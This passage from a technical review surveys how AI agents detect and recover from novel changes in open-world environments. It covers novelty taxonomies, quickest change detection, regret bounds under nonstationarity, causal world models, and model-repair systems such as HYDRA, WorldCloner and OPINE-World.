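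Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, divides uses of the phrase into partially open and fully open worlds. Xu argues that researchers need a fully open world to evaluate intelligence, because a partially open one may shift their attention to skill at particular problems. Partially open and closed worlds can still be useful in research if researchers examine the assumptions behind their systems. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, had argued that an agent with general intelligence should solve problems that neither it nor its developers have encountered. A problem no longer qualifies once a developer has tested and debugged an agent on it. By this standard, even a published list of novelty types is a concern, because developers can use it to prepare their agents.

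### Does a list of types close the world again?

Boult and colleagues object to any theory that works by generating novelties, and cite Langley's as an example. They argue that if someone can enumerate the possible worlds and the transformations between them, these "form, by definition, a closed world".

They are right that such a theory must be incomplete. Molineaux and colleagues can combine their transformations into infinitely many novelties, but none can remove a robot's GPS signal, because their language cannot express changes in what an agent observes. Chadwick and colleagues accept that the eight types may not cover every novelty, and Holder and colleagues write that true open-world tasks are those nobody has yet considered.

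In theory, the framework of Boult and colleagues avoids the problem because it determines whether a given state is new and doesn't have to generate one. But anyone running an experiment must still choose a dissimilarity measure and the features of the world it compares. Boult and colleagues define their CartPole world as a fixed list of quantities, so it contains a pendulum only if someone adds one.

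An incomplete list can still be a fair basis for testing, because designers may know a type of change without knowing the instance. SAIL-ON relied on this. The Monopoly evaluators gave design teams some example novelties but kept others secret for the evaluations. A team that knows properties can change colour doesn't know which ones will. Monopoly has 22 coloured properties, so if each could be any of nine colours (the usual eight or lime green), the number of possible boards would be

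9²² ≈ 10²¹,

which is far too many to prepare for one at a time.

But the team doesn't have to prepare for them one at a time. Its agent could read the colours at the start of each game, count the properties in each group and work out when it may build. This short routine covers all 10²¹ boards. Extra dice, another of the published examples, can be handled in the same way. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk, two squares ahead. With three dice the chance is zero, because the lowest roll is three. An agent that treats the number of dice as a variable can recalculate this for any number. The reply that the instances are unknown fails in such cases, because the designer has already supplied a response to all of them.

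It works better for a type such as "interactions". A team building a chess agent might know that interactions may change, but not whether a capture will lose the agent a piece, give it an extra turn or make two pieces swap places. No short routine covers every possibility, so the agent has to infer the new rule from what happens. However, the agent has to do this work only because the type is so vague. A more specific type would make diagnosis easier for the agent, but it would also let the designer do more of the work in advance.

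A change can also be too large for the agent's old knowledge to help. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that an extreme change to the rules may in effect turn one game into another. The agent would then have to learn a new game, and Langley's assumption that most of its expertise is still correct would not hold.

The most serious difficulty arises when a change fits none of the listed types. Suppose a chess robot diagnoses problems by checking only the eight types, and its camera loses sight of one corner of the board. Pieces that move there seem to vanish, so the robot may conclude that the corner destroys pieces and stop using those squares. It would be making a closed-world assumption by treating its list of kinds of change as complete.

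The robot can still check the eight types first, as long as it can also conclude that none of them fits. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) develops a theory of how a predictor can detect that its set of hypotheses is wrong. Such a detector would show when the robot needs to look beyond its list, but not what it should look for.

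## How quickly could any agent notice a change and recover?

Langley wants agents to recover from changes quickly and with little experience, but there are limits to how quickly any agent can do this. Statisticians have calculated the minimum delay in detecting a change in noisy readings, and machine-learning theorists have calculated how much reward an agent may have to lose while it relearns. Other theorems concern whether an agent can discover an action it lacks, and what it must know to cope with many different changes.

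### Noticing a change in noisy readings

Suppose the underwater vehicle normally travels at 1.0 metre per second, and kelp round its propeller slows it to 0.8. Its speed sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 16% of normal readings are 0.8 or lower, so one such reading is weak evidence of a problem, and the vehicle has to combine several.

A standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It gives each reading x a score,

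z = log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

where f₀(x) is how likely the reading is at the normal speed and f₁(x) how likely it is at the lower one. In this example the score works out as z = 5 × (0.9 − x), so readings below 0.9 count as evidence of a change and readings above 0.9 count against it. The detector adds each score to a running total W, but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + zₙ).

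It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. In the table, the kelp catches the propeller after the third reading.

| Reading (m/s) | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.10 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Without the reset, the total would fall to about −500 after 1,000 normal readings, because the average score at the normal speed is −0.5. It would then take about 1,000 slow readings to bring the total back to zero.

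After the change the average score is +0.5. This average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence of the change each reading carries, in units called nats. For a drop of size d and noise with standard deviation σ, it is

I = d² / 2σ² = 0.2² / (2 × 0.2²) = 0.5 nats.

A lower threshold gives faster detection but more false alarms. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms. As Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*, the statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay is roughly

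log γ / I,

and that CUSUM achieves it. Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable readings before it. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that by this measure no detector beats CUSUM at any false-alarm rate.

With one false alarm per 10,000 readings, log γ is about 9.2, so the vehicle needs about 18 readings to detect the kelp. The table shows how the number of readings needed changes with the size of the drop, the noise and the false-alarm rate.

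| Drop in speed | Sensor noise | Nats per reading | Delay at one false alarm per 10,000 readings | Delay at one per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.2 | 0.5 | 18 readings | 28 readings |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.2 | 0.125 | 74 readings | 111 readings |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.1 | 2 | 5 readings | 7 readings |

Making false alarms 100 times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only half, but halving the size of the drop quadruples the delay. A designer who wants faster detection therefore gains more from a better sensor than from tolerating more false alarms.

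These figures are approximate. Setting the threshold at log γ guarantees an average of at least γ readings between false alarms. The average is usually higher, so a designer could lower the threshold a little and detect the change sooner. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) gives more precise formulas for related detectors, adding a constant to the estimated delay. The basic theory assumes that the readings are independent, though later work extends it to many cases where they are not.

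*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to language models, where the change is the point at which a model starts to make things up. It estimates that a signal with 33 features carries about 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay would be about log 100 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens.

### When the new condition is unknown

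The vehicle's designers would not normally know in advance that the speed will fall to exactly 0.8, and a detector built for 0.8 can miss other changes. If the speed fell only to 0.95, the average score would be 5 × (0.9 − 0.95) = −0.25, and the total would keep returning to zero.

Lorden also studied a detector that considers every possible starting time for the change and every possible new speed, and uses the combination that best explains the readings. If the last m readings have an average of x̄, their best score is

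m (x̄ − 1.0)² / (2 × 0.2²).

Twenty readings averaging 0.8 score 10, and about 295 readings averaging 0.95 score 9.2. The threshold has to be slightly higher than before, because a detector that tries many explanations is more likely to find one that fits random noise. But when false alarms are rare, the delay is still roughly log γ / I, whatever the new speed is. The main drawback is that this detector needs more memory and computation than CUSUM, because it uses past readings instead of a single stored number. *Quickest Change Detection* describes versions that need only a recent window of readings.

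The new condition must still belong to a family that the designer chose, here a different average speed. A change that does not affect the sensor carries zero nats per reading, so the formula gives an infinite delay. For example, analyzing the vehicle's speed would not reveal kelp growing over a camera that the vehicle was not using.

An agent can also check whether its observations still fit any of its hypotheses. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* proves that a computer can estimate how many more observations certain learners with a fixed, finite set of hypotheses will need before accepting a hypothesis or rejecting them all.

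### What relearning costs

After detecting a change, an agent may have to try actions that turn out badly before it finds a good policy. Reinforcement-learning theorists measure the lost reward as dynamic regret. At each step they compare the agent's reward with what the best policy for the environment at that moment would earn, and they add up the differences.

No useful guarantee is possible if the environment can change without limit, so theorists set a variation budget. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it as

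B = Σ dist(Mₜ, Mₜ₋₁),

where Mₜ is the Markov decision process at time t, and the distance measures how much its rewards and transition probabilities have changed since the step before. Suppose pushing a door earns the delivery robot one point on average, and then staff rehang the door and pushing earns nothing. If we count only the change in reward, this uses 1 unit of the budget. A door that gradually gets stiffer, so that the average falls by 0.01 on each of 100 days, also uses 1 unit. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) considers it the main advantage of the variation budget that it covers both slow and abrupt changes.

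For an environment with S states and A actions, over T steps, the best possible worst-case regret grows roughly as

(S × A × B)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

ignoring constants, logarithms and the length of each episode. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) gives an algorithm that comes close to this, which makes it an upper bound. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a lower bound that depends on the budget and the number of episodes in the same way, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

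The lower bound comes from changes that are too small to learn about before the next one arrives. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) sketches the argument for a simpler problem without states. Here is a version with two actions:

1. Divide the T steps into blocks of L steps, and pick the better action afresh for each block.
2. Make the two actions differ in average reward by about 1/√L. Within L steps, the agent can't reliably tell which is better.
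3. The agent therefore loses about L × 1/√L = √L points per block, or T/√L in total.
4. Each new block uses about 1/√L of the budget, and there are T/L blocks, so B = T/L^(3/2). The shortest blocks the budget allows have L = (T/B)^(2/3), which gives a total loss of B^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

With a million steps and a budget of 1, each block lasts 10,000 steps, the actions differ by 0.01 points, and the total loss is about 10,000 points. In an unchanging environment, the loss would be about the square root of the number of steps, or 1,000 points.

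Dividing the formula by T gives an average loss per step proportional to (B/T)^(1/3). If changes become rarer over time, the average loss shrinks towards zero. If the environment keeps changing at the same rate, B grows in proportion to T and the average loss does not approach zero, however long the agent practises. Reducing the amount of change to an eighth only halves the loss. This supports Langley's assumption that the environment must change more slowly than the agent learns.

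The algorithms behind the upper bounds work by forgetting. The one in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* divides time into

B^(2/3) × T^(1/3) / (S × A)^(1/3)

periods and starts learning again in each one. With 10 states, 10 actions, a budget of 10 and a million steps, it would restart 100 times, once every 10,000 steps. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead uses only the most recent W steps of experience. In its analysis, one part of the regret grows with W because older data are out of date, and another shrinks as W grows because estimates from more data are more accurate.

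Choosing the number of restarts requires knowing the budget in advance, which is difficult when changes are unexpected. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* also presents a version that adapts to an unknown budget. But neither version would satisfy Langley, because both discard everything the agent knows, including what is still correct.

The lower bound does not rule out the rapid recovery Langley wants, because it applies to the hardest environments, where changes are abrupt but small. A robot that fails every time it pushes a door can notice the change within a few attempts. The variation budget also measures only the total amount of change and doesn't use Langley's other assumption, that most of the old model remains correct. An agent that could use this assumption might recover much faster than the formula implies.

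Total regret is also an incomplete measure of recovery. Many of these results assume that the agent starts afresh each episode, so it can lose at most one episode's reward to a disastrous mistake. That assumption fails for a vehicle that sinks while relearning, because it cannot start another episode.

### Discovering a missing action

The regret bounds assume that the agent knows all its possible actions, so they would not cover a robot that has no action for pressing a lift button. Halpern and colleagues worked out when such an agent can find what it lacks by using their "explore" action. Let D(t) be the chance that the t-th attempt reveals a missing action, given that one exists and all earlier attempts have failed. If every attempt can fail, the agent can learn to behave near-optimally only if

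D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … = ∞.

One of their examples has D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², so the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The probability that all of the first t attempts fail is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)),

which is always more than one half. However long the robot explores, it has less than an even chance of discovering the button. This remains true even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward that action would bring.

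Now suppose the chances fall more slowly, as D(t) = 1/(t + 1). Their sum is infinite, and the probability that t attempts all fail is 1/(t + 1), which shrinks towards zero. The robot would need 99 attempts to have a 99% chance of finding the button, and 9,999 for a 99.99% chance. With a constant 1% chance per attempt, it would need 459 and 917 attempts for the same two levels. If the sum goes to infinity extremely slowly, the robot will eventually succeed, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the required reliability.

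How the chance of discovery changes with each failed try depends on the search. If the robot tries random movements from a finite list, the chance stays constant. If it systematically checks a panel for a button that must be there, the chance rises as it rules out places. In a search for a mathematical proof, the chance falls, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. Halpern and colleagues conclude that if discovery would take exponential time, engineers should design the actions themselves.

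When the sum is infinite, their algorithm URMAX, an extension of RMAX, learns to behave near-optimally without knowing how many states or actions there are. It starts with guesses for both numbers and restarts with larger ones if they prove too small. In each state, it explores until the chances of discovery add up to log(4N/δ), where N is the assumed number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With the delivery robot's 160 situations, a 5% probability of failure and a constant 1% chance of discovery, it needs 946 attempts per situation, or about 150,000 in all.

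This is far from Langley's "limited experience". URMAX also needs to know D(t) in advance, but a designer can rarely say how likely a robot is to discover an action nobody has thought of. The theorem does suggest that prior knowledge would help by raising the chance of discovery on each attempt. That chance would be much higher for a robot that has learned to try buttons on unfamiliar machines.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

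Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, concluded that an agent that copes well with many kinds of change must have learned a causal model, which represents which variables influence which others and how strongly. Such a model can predict the effects of an intervention. For example, a noisy propeller and a low speed may occur together because kelp causes both, and a causal model would predict that muffling the noise would not make the vehicle faster.

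They treat each change in the environment as an intervention on one or more variables, such as fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a constant. A change can also be a mixture of interventions, each with a known probability. They prove that if an agent chooses optimally under every such change, an observer can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's reward from the agent's choices alone.

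A small example shows the idea behind the proof. The underwater vehicle can take a channel, earning 10 points if it is clear and none if it is blocked, or go round for a certain 6 points. The observer wants to know p, the probability that the channel is blocked. Suppose someone clears the channel with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, and the vehicle knows q. An optimal vehicle takes the channel if its chance of being clear is more than 60%, so it switches routes when

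(1 − q) × p = 0.4.

If the vehicle switches at q = 0.5, p must be 0.8. The observer can repeat the test after removing all the kelp. If the vehicle now switches at q = 0.2, the channel is blocked only half the time without kelp, so kelp must be one of the causes. The vehicle never stated either probability, but it needed equivalent information to choose correctly.

Even an agent with some regret must have learned an approximate causal model if that regret is small, and the maximum error in the model's probabilities then grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, a good enough causal model lets an agent choose well after a change.

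The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent performs well under all mixtures of interventions on all the relevant variables, which is a very large set of changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred and adapts without further training.
- Its decision does not alter the conditions that determine its reward. Choosing a route doesn't move the kelp, but steering changes the vehicle's position, so the theorem does not cover steering.
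- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore it.
- The environment is not one of a few finely tuned exceptions in which a variable's influence happens to cancel out.

Richens and Everitt argue that an agent facing unknown changes needs at least as much knowledge as one told which change has occurred, because being told makes the task easier. They also expected the theorem to extend to decisions that affect the environment, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that makes this extension. But a change that adds new variables does not fit naturally into their framework, so the theorem hardly applies to a robot that encounters a lift for the first time.

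Related work considers agents that face a variety of goals instead of a changing environment. According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that can achieve many long-term goals must have learned how its actions change the environment, though an agent that cares only about the next step need not have. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average, and allows it to choose at random. In one test, the agent bets on whether an action will have a certain result more than k times in n attempts. If n is 10,000 and the agent's average regret is 2%, Nayebi's formula implies that an observer could recover the environment's transition probabilities with an average error of about 0.05 or less, but this assumes those probabilities never change.

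The theorem supports the view that agents need causal knowledge, but it doesn't require the explicit models Langley prefers, with separate concepts, maps, skills and processes. It applies to any architecture and training method, and Richens and Everitt say only that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. A neural network could therefore meet the requirement without any part that a programmer would recognize as a map or an operator.

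The theorem also describes agents that already know enough to handle a change, whereas Langley's agent starts with a faulty model and has to repair it. An explicit model might make the repair easier. If the vehicle stores the effect of its propeller separately from the effect of currents, it can revise one without changing the other. In a neural network, the same knowledge may be spread over millions of numbers. Although an outside observer can reconstruct that knowledge from thousands of the agent's choices, the agent itself may not be able to find and correct the part that is wrong.

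## How do agents find and repair faults in their own models?

Researchers have built several agents that compare their models' predictions with what happens and change the model when the two disagree. These agents differ in how much they can change. Some can correct a number, such as the strength of gravity, or a rule about which key opens a door. Such corrections aren't enough for the delivery robot when a lift replaces its corridor door, because its model has no term for a lift.

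### Correcting a physical model

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA, a framework for planning agents that revise their own models. Planners usually read their operators from a file in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Standard PDDL covers only the effects of the agent's own actions and treats each action as instantaneous (*ExoPredicator*, 2025). HYDRA uses an extension, PDDL+, which adds events and processes that the agent does not control. One of its test worlds is Science Birds, a version of the video game Angry Birds in which the player launches birds from a slingshot at pigs hiding in structures. The agent chooses the launch, after which the bird's flight is a process and its collision with a wooden block is an event.

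HYDRA monitors what it observes, how the state of the world changes and how well it performs. When these differ from its expectations, it searches through small edits to its model for one that brings the predicted path closer to the observed path.

Suppose a bird leaves the slingshot horizontally at 20 metres per second. In the agent's model, gravity is 10 m/s², but in the game it has dropped to 8. The agent records the bird's position after 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds, measures how many metres each is from the predicted position, and adds up the squares of these distances to get a mismatch score.

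| Model | Predicted fall at the three times (m) | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.25, 5, 11.25 | 6.1 |
| Launch speed raised to 22 | 1.25, 5, 11.25 | 20.1 |
| Gravity lowered to 9 | 1.13, 4.5, 10.13 | 1.5 |
| Gravity lowered to 8 | 1, 4, 9 | 0 |

A higher launch speed makes the match worse, because the model then puts the bird too far forward as well as too low. Lowering gravity improves the match, so the agent keeps lowering it until the error disappears. The agent finds the cause and repairs the model in the same search, and an engineer can read the result in the file.

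The search grows quickly if several things change at once, so Mohan and colleagues assume that at most one novelty appears in each trial, that it arrives between games and that it lasts. They justify this by analogy with machine faults. If each of 20 parts has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that exactly one fails is about 17%, and the chance that exactly two fail is under 2%. But changes in an open world often share a cause, as when Langley's underwater vehicle enters a new region.

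Mohan and colleagues tested HYDRA in Science Birds, in a version of CartPole where the cart moves in two dimensions, and in a task based on the video game Minecraft. They report that HYDRA adapted to certain kinds of novelty after few interactions, while the same changes could make a trained reinforcement-learning policy ineffective. None of the three environments could introduce a new kind of action or a new goal for the agent.

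HYDRA can repair its model only if the designer included the right parts. Mohan and colleagues recommend modelling as many relevant aspects of the environment as is feasible, so that the search has something to adjust. Each addition slows planning, and planning in PDDL+ is already undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. One of their novelties is a storm that affects the birds' flight. If the model had no term for wind, HYDRA could only compensate by editing existing numbers, for example by lowering the launch speed. That correction might work for one shot and fail for the next, because the wind's effect depends on how long the bird is in the air.

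### Learning and discarding rules

HYDRA's designers wrote its model by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents WorldCloner, an agent that learns its model as a set of rules. Each rule consists of an action, the range of situations in which it applies, and the resulting change.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of numbered cells. It steps forward from cell 2 and reaches cell 3, so it writes a rule that covers only cell 2. When the same action has the same effect in cell 6, it widens the rule to cover cells 2 to 6, including some it has not tried. If an obstacle then blocks its step forward from cell 4, it splits the rule into one for cells 2 to 3 and one for cells 5 to 6, and writes a separate rule for cell 4. It can make each of these corrections after a single observation, without storing earlier observations.

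The agent stops learning once its rules and policy work well. It resumes learning if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if its predictions keep failing in the same situation. This threshold is cautious, since one failure would be conclusive in a game without randomness.

One of the tests takes place on a grid of eight by eight cells, where the agent has to fetch a yellow key, unlock a yellow door and reach a goal behind it. The researchers then change the lock so that only a blue key opens it:

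1. The agent brings the yellow key to the door as usual, but the door stays locked. After repeated failures it detects a novelty.
2. It deletes the rule that the yellow key opens the door and writes one saying that the key has no effect.
3. Its actions still come from a neural network that has learned to fetch the yellow key. WorldCloner retrains the network partly on simulated runs, in which the new rules predict the results. In these runs the door never opens, so the network gradually stops favouring that route.
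4. The agent explores more and eventually tries the blue key. It then writes a rule for that key and uses it in further simulated runs.

About 40% of the training data after a change was simulated and 60% real. With more simulation, the agent did not fully recover.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO, which has no model of the world, and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural model and trains its policy entirely on simulated experience. The table shows how many real steps each agent needed after the change to get within 5% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

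| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue key replaces yellow key | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |

WorldCloner beat PPO each time but needed more steps than DreamerV2 to learn about the key. Its clearest advantage was that it needed less computation, since DreamerV2 updated its policy more than 200 times as often on that task. WorldCloner also had some help, because its rule learner received ready-made features such as each object's colour and position, while DreamerV2 had to learn its own representation.

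These numbers are very large for a grid of 64 cells. At one step per second, 980,000 steps would take 11 days. Most of the delay came from finding the blue key and retraining the network, rather than from updating the model. WorldCloner can delete a faulty rule after one observation, and in an empty grid it learned to predict almost perfectly within about 2,000 steps. An agent that searched its rules for a plan could have used the new rule immediately.

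When lava became harmless, a shorter route to the goal opened. The old route still worked, so an agent that kept to it had no failed prediction to learn from. DreamerV2 had not found the shortcut after 2.5 million steps. PPO and WorldCloner found it only because their policies sometimes varied at random, and both took more than 25,000 steps to react. Langley's problem statement excludes this case because performance has not dropped, but a delivery robot that never discovered a new shortcut would waste time on every trip.

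### Experimenting when a plan fails

The architecture of Goel and colleagues includes deliberate experiments, much as a person whose key no longer worked would probably try another. It combines a planner with reinforcement learning and counterfactual reasoning, which means working out what would happen if the facts were different. In its Minecraft-like test world, the agent has to make a pogo stick by cutting down trees, turning the logs into planks and sticks, collecting other materials and combining them at a crafting table. Traders offer goods, and a rival competes for the same materials.

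The knowledge base contains facts and operators. Each operator has an executor, a routine that carries it out through small movements. Before and after every operator, the agent compares the state it expects with the state it observes, and its response to a mismatch depends on what failed.

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The planner finds no plan | Explore unseen places and interact with unfamiliar things |
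| An operator's preconditions unexpectedly don't hold | Correct the facts and plan again |
| An operator has only some of its expected effects | Correct the operator and plan again |
| An operator has none of its expected effects | Guess new preconditions, look for unknown effects of other operators, or learn a new executor |

If the crafting table disappears, for example, there is no plan for making a pogo stick, so the agent may open a safe, look in other rooms or approach the traders to find another table. If a new character appears, the agent tries the operators it already uses on other characters. It limits how long it explores, because it could otherwise investigate endless details irrelevant to the pogo stick.

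*RAPid-Learn*, an earlier system from the same group, shows how the agent learns a new executor. If a rubber tree appears and the usual operator for extracting rubber fails, *RAPid-Learn* starts a reinforcement learner at the point of failure. The learner favours actions that are new or that involve the failed operator, and it sometimes begins by walking to an unfamiliar object. It learns to stand one block away from the tree, place a tap beside it and then extract the rubber. It can stop once it reaches a situation from which the planner can complete the task, so it doesn't have to relearn how to make a pogo stick. In the tests, this took less experience than transferring and retraining a whole policy.

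A separate team tested the later architecture with novelties it had kept secret from the developers. Goel and colleagues report that the agents completed their tasks efficiently despite a variety of changes.

In *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) let the agent decide when to return to planning. Their simulated robot has to walk along a row of cells and switch on a light, but its planner's model leaves out the doors in the way. When the robot gets stuck, a reinforcement learner takes over. It can call the planner as one of its actions, and it earns a reward only if the light goes on. The planner can complete the task once the door is open, but calling it in front of a shut door gets the robot stuck again. This "bridge policy" took less experience to learn than several alternatives, including reinforcement learning alone, and it also worked in rows with more doors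 than in training.

The bridge policy restores performance without repairing the model. The planner's model still predicts that the robot will pass through each door, so the robot has to get stuck at every one before the bridge policy takes over. The planner also couldn't choose sensibly between a route with five doors and a slightly longer one with none, because its model contains no doors. A bridge policy arguably meets Langley's call for revised expertise that makes performance acceptable again, but it gives the agent no knowledge about doors that it could use for any other purpose.

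### The smallest change to the rules

In Monopoly, an agent also has to learn from what its opponents do. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, describe an agent that works out what the board should look like after each turn and compares this with the real board. It treats several kinds of mismatch as evidence of new rules:

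- The board has changed in an unexpected way although nobody acted.
- A player has performed an action that is not in the agent's knowledge base.
- An action is impossible although all its preconditions hold.
- An action is possible although one of its preconditions does not hold.

In one example from Thai and colleagues, players can stay in jail as long as they like if they pay the bank a fee whenever they receive rent. The agent adds the unfamiliar action to its knowledge base, but it has to discover its preconditions and effects by interacting with the game. It applies this knowledge in the next game of the tournament. Thai and colleagues report high rates of detection and adaptation in third-party tests.

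Observations often fit more than one new rule, so an agent needs a way to choose. Coltrane (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) is a system designed to identify a change quickly from a few observations. It represents the rules as a program, looks for the smallest change to that program that explains what happened, and then searches through possible moves under the new rules.

In Monopoly, for example, a player who passes the "Go" square receives $200. Suppose the next three players to pass it receive only $100. One explanation is that the payment is now $100, which takes a single edit to the program. Another is that players who own a railway receive $100 and everyone else still receives $200, which takes perhaps three edits. If all three players own railways, both explanations fit. If each edit halves an explanation's prior probability, the agent prefers the first explanation because it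 is four times as likely as the second. But if a fourth player, who owns no railway, then receives $200, the first explanation is wrong and the agent has to accept the second.

Dice make this harder, because almost any sequence of rolls is possible under the old rules. The program can still detect a change if it assigns probabilities to results. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 64 that a die is loaded to show six half the time rather than fair. Each six is three times as likely with the loaded die, so four sixes in a row multiply the odds by 81 and make the loaded die slightly more likely than the fair one.

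A preference for small changes suits Langley's assumption that most of the old model is still correct, but it also discourages an agent from adding new concepts. A model that lacks the concept of a loan between players would need many edits to describe one, so an agent with little evidence would prefer a few small patches, such as treating a loan as a random gift followed by a random fine. These patches become less attractive only as the agent sees more loans and has to explain each repayment separately.

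### Repairing operators from their names

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it makes sense. Suppose someone deletes an effect from the delivery robot's "pick up parcel" operator, so that picking up a parcel no longer puts it in the gripper. A plan to pick up the parcel, move and put it down now fails at the last step, because "put down parcel" requires the gripper to hold the parcel. Restoring the effect would fix the plan. Deleting that precondition would too, but the robot could then deliver parcels it had never collected. Both repairs take one edit, but a person can easily tell from the operators' names which one is right.

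Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested whether language models, mainly open-weight ones that anyone can download, can use such clues. The models had to repair 12 planning domains in which earlier researchers had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain came with plans that should work and plans that should fail at a particular step. The paper compares the models with published results from a symbolic solver, which finds the smallest set of edits that satisfies every test and breaks ties arbitrarily.

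They compared each repair with the correct one using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed edits that are correct) and recall (the share of correct edits that the system proposed). If a repair requires six edits and the system proposes four, three of them correct, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.6.

| Method | F1 score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
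| Symbolic solver | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the tests | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, shown the tests | 0.82 | 92% |

The language models were much better at finding the intended repair, but they could not guarantee a working one. On a domain called Thoughtful, both models in the table passed only 6% of the tests. That domain accounts for nearly all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's shortfall, since an average of 92% over all 12 domains means it averaged close to 100% on the other 11. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend using a language model to rank the repairs and a solver to make sure that the tests pass.

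With default settings and no tests in the prompt, the best F1 score rose from 0.53 among models released in 2025 to 0.85 among those released in 2026. However, the domains are public, so the models' training data may have included the correct versions.

The results are also better evidence about fixing typing errors than about adapting to a changing world. The researchers introduced errors into correct files, so the right repair always restored the usual meaning of the names. They left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading. After a real change, ordinary names can mislead too. A language model given a yellow key, a yellow door and an operator that no longer connects them might restore the old rule, even though WorldCloner's door now needs the blue key. To avoid this mistake, the model would have to give more weight to evidence from failed actions than to the names.

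The prompts told the models not to introduce new predicates, so they could only rearrange the existing vocabulary. If a file didn't mention lifts, no permitted repair could add one.

### Noticing that a concept is missing

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that can write new concepts into its model. The agent is tested on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. It sees coloured pixels and has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and how to win. Later levels can introduce new objects and rules.

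A language model controls the agent and keeps its knowledge in three forms. Notes in English record guesses and open questions. A table counts the outcomes of each action the agent has tried on each type of object. A Python program identifies the objects in the pixels, predicts the result of each action and searches for a plan. When a prediction fails, the agent stops its plan, collects a few related examples and rewrites the program until it reproduces every step so far.

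The table of counts helps the agent notice that a concept is missing. The games are deterministic, so if the results of an action vary, the agent has treated different situations as the same. Suppose it has pressed "right" ten times, and the player moved six times and stayed put four times. The agent looks for a condition that separates these cases, and finds that there was a wall to the player's right in all four failures. It adds a function called "blocked_right" to its program:

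| Situation | Moved | Stayed put | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 | 4 | 0.45 |
| No wall to the right | 6 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Wall to the right | 0 | 4 | 0.20 |

The uncertainty score is

1 − (count of the most common result) / (number of attempts + 1),

which approaches zero as consistent results accumulate. The agent uses the scores to decide where to explore next. Actions with mixed results or few attempts get priority, even if they aren't part of any known route to the goal.

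Mixed results can have other causes. The agent may have put two kinds of object in one category, such as blocks that slide and walls that don't, or it may have confused two objects. A condition can also fit by luck. If an irrelevant condition holds in six of the ten attempts, the chance that those are exactly the six successful moves is 1 in 210, and an agent that can invent conditions freely could try hundreds of them. OPINE-World therefore accepts a new condition only if it reduces uncertainty by a minimum amount and leaves a large enough group of attempts with nearly consistent results. It also has to keep checking the resulting program against new observations.

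With the language model Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games. It averaged 78.4% on a scale that compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. Opus alone scored 1.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.5% alone and 84.3% with OPINE-World. Courtis and colleagues then removed the table of counts from the Opus version to measure the table's contribution.

| | With the table | Without it |
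|---|---|---|
| Average score | 78.4% | 58.2% |
| Games completed | 20 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
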